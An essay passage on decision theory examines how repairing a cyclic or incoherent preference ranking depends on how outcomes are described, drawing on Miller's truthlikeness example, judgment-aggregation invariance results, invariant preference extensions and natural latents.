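In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) explains why Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his own theory outside small worlds. Savage expected people to start with snap judgments, work out what they would believe after every piece of information they might receive, and revise the judgments until they were consistent. He did something similar when Allais pointed out a conflict in Savage's choices. People therefore repair their judgments before the axioms apply, and the theory doesn't specify how they should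 do it.

In a larger world, nobody can consider every possibility in advance. Suppose someone thinks event E is more likely than event F, then learns that event B has happened, where E and F are both special cases of B. Bayes' rule divides both probabilities by the probability of B, so E remains more likely. Binmore argues that this is right for someone who had already thought through what B would mean, but that anyone who hadn't would be foolish not to think again, and might reasonably decide that F is more likely.

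Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further and treats small worlds as frameworks that people construct to make judgments. On that view, someone who adopts a new list of outcomes may be forming preferences for the first time, and a repair would then have no earlier preferences to preserve.

### Closeness depends on the language

Minimal-edit repair looks for the nearest coherent ranking, so it needs a way to measure distance. Philosophers of science faced a similar problem in the 1970s when they tried to define how close a false theory is to the truth. One proposal was to count a theory's errors. David Miller objected that the count depends on the language in which the theory is stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example in its entry on truthlikeness.

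Suppose the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy. Call weather "Minnesotan" if it is either both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is either both hot and windy or neither. The same three theories can then be stated in two ways:

| Theory in ordinary terms | Errors | The same theory in the new terms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | Not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
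| Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | Not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | Not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

In the new terms, the best theory becomes the worst. We can't dismiss these terms as logically more complicated, because a speaker who started with them could define "rainy" as "both hot and Minnesotan, or neither".

The same trick works on the traveller's cycle. Three statements describe the cycle: Italy beats France, France beats Portugal, and Portugal beats Italy. Each of the three nearest rankings makes one of them false. A second description keeps the first statement, but replaces the second with "the first and second preferences are both as stated or both reversed" and the third with the same claim about the first and third preferences. All three statements in this description are also true of the cycle. But the ranking France, Portugal,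 Italy now makes all three false, so it goes from joint nearest to furthest. The other two rankings still make only one statement false.

A defender of counting can reply that some terms are more natural than others. This is plausible for the traveller's preferences, since people compare countries in pairs and rarely ask whether two of their preferences match. The reply doesn't help with splitting, though, because "Italy" and "Rome" are both natural terms.

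Another reply, from Pavel Tichý, is that the two sets of statements don't mean the same thing. In that case, two groups of weather researchers could respond to the same evidence in the same way, and one would be close to the truth while the other was far from it. The encyclopedia entry presents this as worrying, and suggests that realists may have to accept that some conceptual frameworks are better than others.

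### Reframing a committee's decision

Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, studied the same problem for groups. Their example is loosely based on the German parliament's debate in 1991 about moving from Bonn to Berlin. Three committee members decide where to put the parliament and the government, each of which must be in one of the two cities:

| | Should the parliament move? | Should the government move? | Should they be in the same city? |
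|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers contradict one another. Any two answers determine the third, so the committee needs to vote on only two questions. If it votes on the parliament and the government, both move. If it votes on the parliament and whether the two should be together, only the parliament moves. If it votes on the government and whether the two should be together, only the government moves. As in the traveller's cycle, three equally strong judgments can't all be kept, and which one the committee overrules depends on which two questions it votes on.

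Cariani and colleagues call a voting rule "translation invariant" if it passes the redescribe-and-repair test for every translation of the voters' views. A translation can be any rearrangement of the complete possibilities, such as the one Miller's new terms produce.

They prove that if there are n voters and at least log₂(n + 2) basic yes-or-no questions, an invariant rule can consider only which groups of voters agree completely, and must adopt the view of one such group. Part of the proof shows that the rule must pick a possibility that some voter supports. Suppose it picks w, which no voter supports. With that many questions, there is another possibility, x, that no voter supports either. A translation that swaps w and x leaves every voter's view unchanged, so the rule must still pick w, but invariance requires it to pick x.

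If every voter has a different view, the rule has to choose one according to who holds it, so it can't treat voters equally. For example, a rule could adopt the most common view and settle ties in favour of the lowest-numbered voter. Cariani and colleagues attribute this unequal treatment to the need to break ties. A rule that may return several views can return all the most common ones, which makes it invariant and lets it treat voters equally. In the Bonn example, this rule returns all three members' views and doesn't choose between them.

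They also prove that a measure of distance stays the same under every translation only if it puts all distinct possibilities equally far apart. If one pair were closer together than another, a translation could move the first pair to where the second had been. A procedure that makes minimal edits by looking for the nearest coherent view therefore can't pass the full test, because no coherent view would be nearer than any other.

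This test is very demanding, however. A procedure that fails it can still be unaffected by splitting, a much milder change than Miller's. Cariani and colleagues themselves suggest a weaker requirement, in which part of the language stays fixed and a rule has to be invariant only among the propositions relevant to a particular question.

### How invariance can turn consistent choices into a contradiction

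Requiring invariance can also create conflicts in preferences that had none. Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, give an example in which someone eats one piece of fruit in each period. Call two possible futures x and y. The person's preferences are stationary if putting the same fruit in front of both futures never changes which one they prefer. Suppose they choose:

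- an apple followed by x over a banana followed by y
- a banana followed by x over an apple followed by y
- cherries followed by y over dragonfruit followed by x
- dragonfruit followed by y over cherries followed by x

These choices contain no cycle, but no complete, stationary ranking fits them. Suppose y is at least as good as x. An apple followed by x is better than a banana followed by y, which by stationarity is at least as good as a banana followed by x. A banana followed by x is better than an apple followed by y, which by stationarity is at least as good as an apple followed by x. An apple followed by x would then be better than itself, which is impossible. The last two choices rule out x being at least as good as y in the same way.

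The argument still works if we replace the fruits with four travel brochures and the futures with Rome and Lisbon. Description invariance then requires the traveller to rank the two cities the same way within each brochure, even if some brochures are more appealing than others. If the traveller's choices across brochures follow the pattern above, a procedure that requires a complete, invariant ranking has to overrule at least one of those choices, even though they were consistent with each other. The alternative is to leave Rome and Lisbon unranked.

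The contradiction arises because ranking x against y also settles how they compare after every fruit, which Caradonna and Chambers (2023) call a knock-on effect. Their paper, *A Note on Invariant Extensions of Preorders*, shows that if preferences contain no cycles and already respect a family of changes, they always extend to a complete ranking that respects the same changes, provided that the order of the changes doesn't matter. The order doesn't matter when a holiday is delayed by one month and then by two, but it does when an apple is put before a banana.

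Invariance can also settle comparisons that nobody made. In an adaptation of another of their examples, the traveller prefers Rome in any month to Lisbon a month earlier or later, and moving both holidays by the same number of months never changes the preference. The traveller must then prefer Rome to Lisbon in the same month. Otherwise, Lisbon in May would be at least as good as Rome in May, which is better than Lisbon in June. By invariance, Lisbon in June would be at least as good as Rome in June, which is better than Lisbon in May, so Lisbon in May would be better than itself.

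### Four responses to the same cycle

Designers of repair procedures can accept the tie or break it using something from outside. The table applies four responses to the traveller's three equally strong preferences, using minimal-edit repair throughout.

| Response | Italy listed once | Italy listed as Rome and Florence | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Three-way tie | Portugal, Italy, France | Nothing |
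| Keep what survives every description | No ranking | No ranking | The set of admissible descriptions |
| Weight countries by their share of hotels | Portugal, Italy, France | Portugal, Italy, France | The measure |
| Privilege one ontology, here countries | Three-way tie | Three-way tie | A reason to prefer countries |
| Let the traveller choose the list | Result for the chosen list | Result for the chosen list | The traveller's choice |

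A cautious procedure repairs the preferences under every admissible description and keeps only the comparisons that all the results share. In this example it keeps none, because each country comes first under one of the splits.

Admitting fewer descriptions can make the answer more useful. Suppose the travel agency never divides Portugal and always divides Italy, France or both. Italy then ranks above France in every result, so the answer can include that comparison. If the undivided list is also admissible, the answer can't include it, because one of that list's three tied rankings puts France above Italy.

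This response is safe because admitting another description can remove a comparison from the result but never reverse one. However, admitting more descriptions can leave fewer comparisons, and someone has to choose which descriptions to admit. Broome's principle would do so, but only with a theory of rational preference. Savage discussed a pilot who risks his life in a stunt, apparently for nothing. If the pilot needs to convince colleagues of his courage, we can reasonably describe the stunt as a form of advertising. That description is less convincing if he only needs to prove his courage to himself. Savage thought there was no firm rule for when such a reinterpretation goes too far.

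Weighting outcomes by their share of the catalogue can keep the repair the same when one outcome is split. Suppose Italy has 50% of the hotels, France 30% and Portugal 20%, and each comparison is weighted by the product of the two shares. Reversing Italy over France then has a weight of 0.15, reversing France over Portugal 0.06, and reversing Portugal over Italy 0.10. The repair with the smallest weight ranks Portugal first, then Italy, then France. Splitting Italy into Rome and Florence divides its 50% between them, so the total weights don't change.

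But if the agency instead uses shares of flights, say 30% for Italy, 50% for France and 20% for Portugal, the smallest repair puts Italy first. If the shares are equal, the tie returns. When one country has the largest share, it always comes second, behind the country the traveller prefers to it, and it is hard to see why the number of hotels should have that effect. Jeffrey's weights are easier to justify, because the chance that an Italian holiday will be in Rome affects how good it is likely to be. The weights in clone-robust reward models also prevent double counting, but someone has to choose the space of possible answers.

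**Privileging one ontology.** If one list of outcomes is the right one, we can translate every other list into it before repairing anything. Some philosophers think that the basic terms of a finished physics would have this status, but those terms wouldn't include larger-scale concepts such as "Italy". John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents, published up to 2025, suggests a test for privileged concepts that can also pick out larger-scale ones.

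The simplest case has two observations, such as thermometer readings from opposite ends of a tank of gas. A hidden variable is a natural latent if we can work it out from either observation alone and if, once we know it, neither observation helps us predict the other. The temperature of the gas meets both conditions, at least approximately.

Suppose a second observer makes the same predictions but explains the readings with a different variable, V, which meets the first condition, so the two readings are independent once V is fixed. We can work out the temperature from either reading, and two independent readings can't always give the same temperature unless V determines it. The temperature is therefore a function of V, and the second observer also has the concept of temperature, perhaps under another name. This is a strong reason to expect some concepts to survive a change of model.

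Using natural latents to choose the list of outcomes doesn't settle the traveller's cycle. Suppose the observations are a hotel's address and a restaurant's menu, and both reveal the city. The city may then be a natural latent, but the country is not, because a Roman address still predicts a Roman menu once we know the country is Italy. If the agency offers two Italian cities but only one in France and one in Portugal, Portugal comes first under the privileged list. If the observations reveal only the country, the privileged list consists of countries and the tie remains. People can also care about distinctions that no observation reveals, such as whether a painting is the original.

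If we are unsure which ontology is right, we could weight each one by its probability, as the encyclopedia entry on truthlikeness suggests for measures of distance. Suppose there is a probability q that Italy should count as two outcomes, and that otherwise each country counts as one. The expected number of reversals needed to undo each preference is then 1 + q for Italy over France, 1 for France over Portugal, and 1 + q for Portugal over Italy. Undoing the preference for France over Portugal takes the fewest for any q above zero, which puts Portugal first, so even a 1% doubt about how to count Italy decides the whole ranking.

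Cariani and colleagues doubt that every decision has a privileged formulation. In the Bonn example, they see no reason to treat the question of whether the parliament and government should be together as less basic than the other two.

**Letting the person choose.** The traveller could decide whether to think about countries or cities. This respects the traveller's view of which differences matter and needs no theory of natural concepts. But it requires the traveller to have such a view, and the agency can influence that view by deciding which lists to offer. In a group, members can also argue for whichever framing favours their side. An invariant rule would prevent this, but Cariani and colleagues prove that, when there are enough basic questions, such a rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes lets voters gain by misreporting their views.

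Looking at a finer list may give the traveller a reason to change one of the three preferences. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models the refinement of values in a version of Jeffrey's framework and shows that it can sometimes dissolve apparent dilemmas between incommensurable values. If the traveller finds no new reasons in the cities, only the choice of list breaks the tie. Splitting the right country can put any of the three first, so a traveller who knows this and picks a list in effect picks a country.
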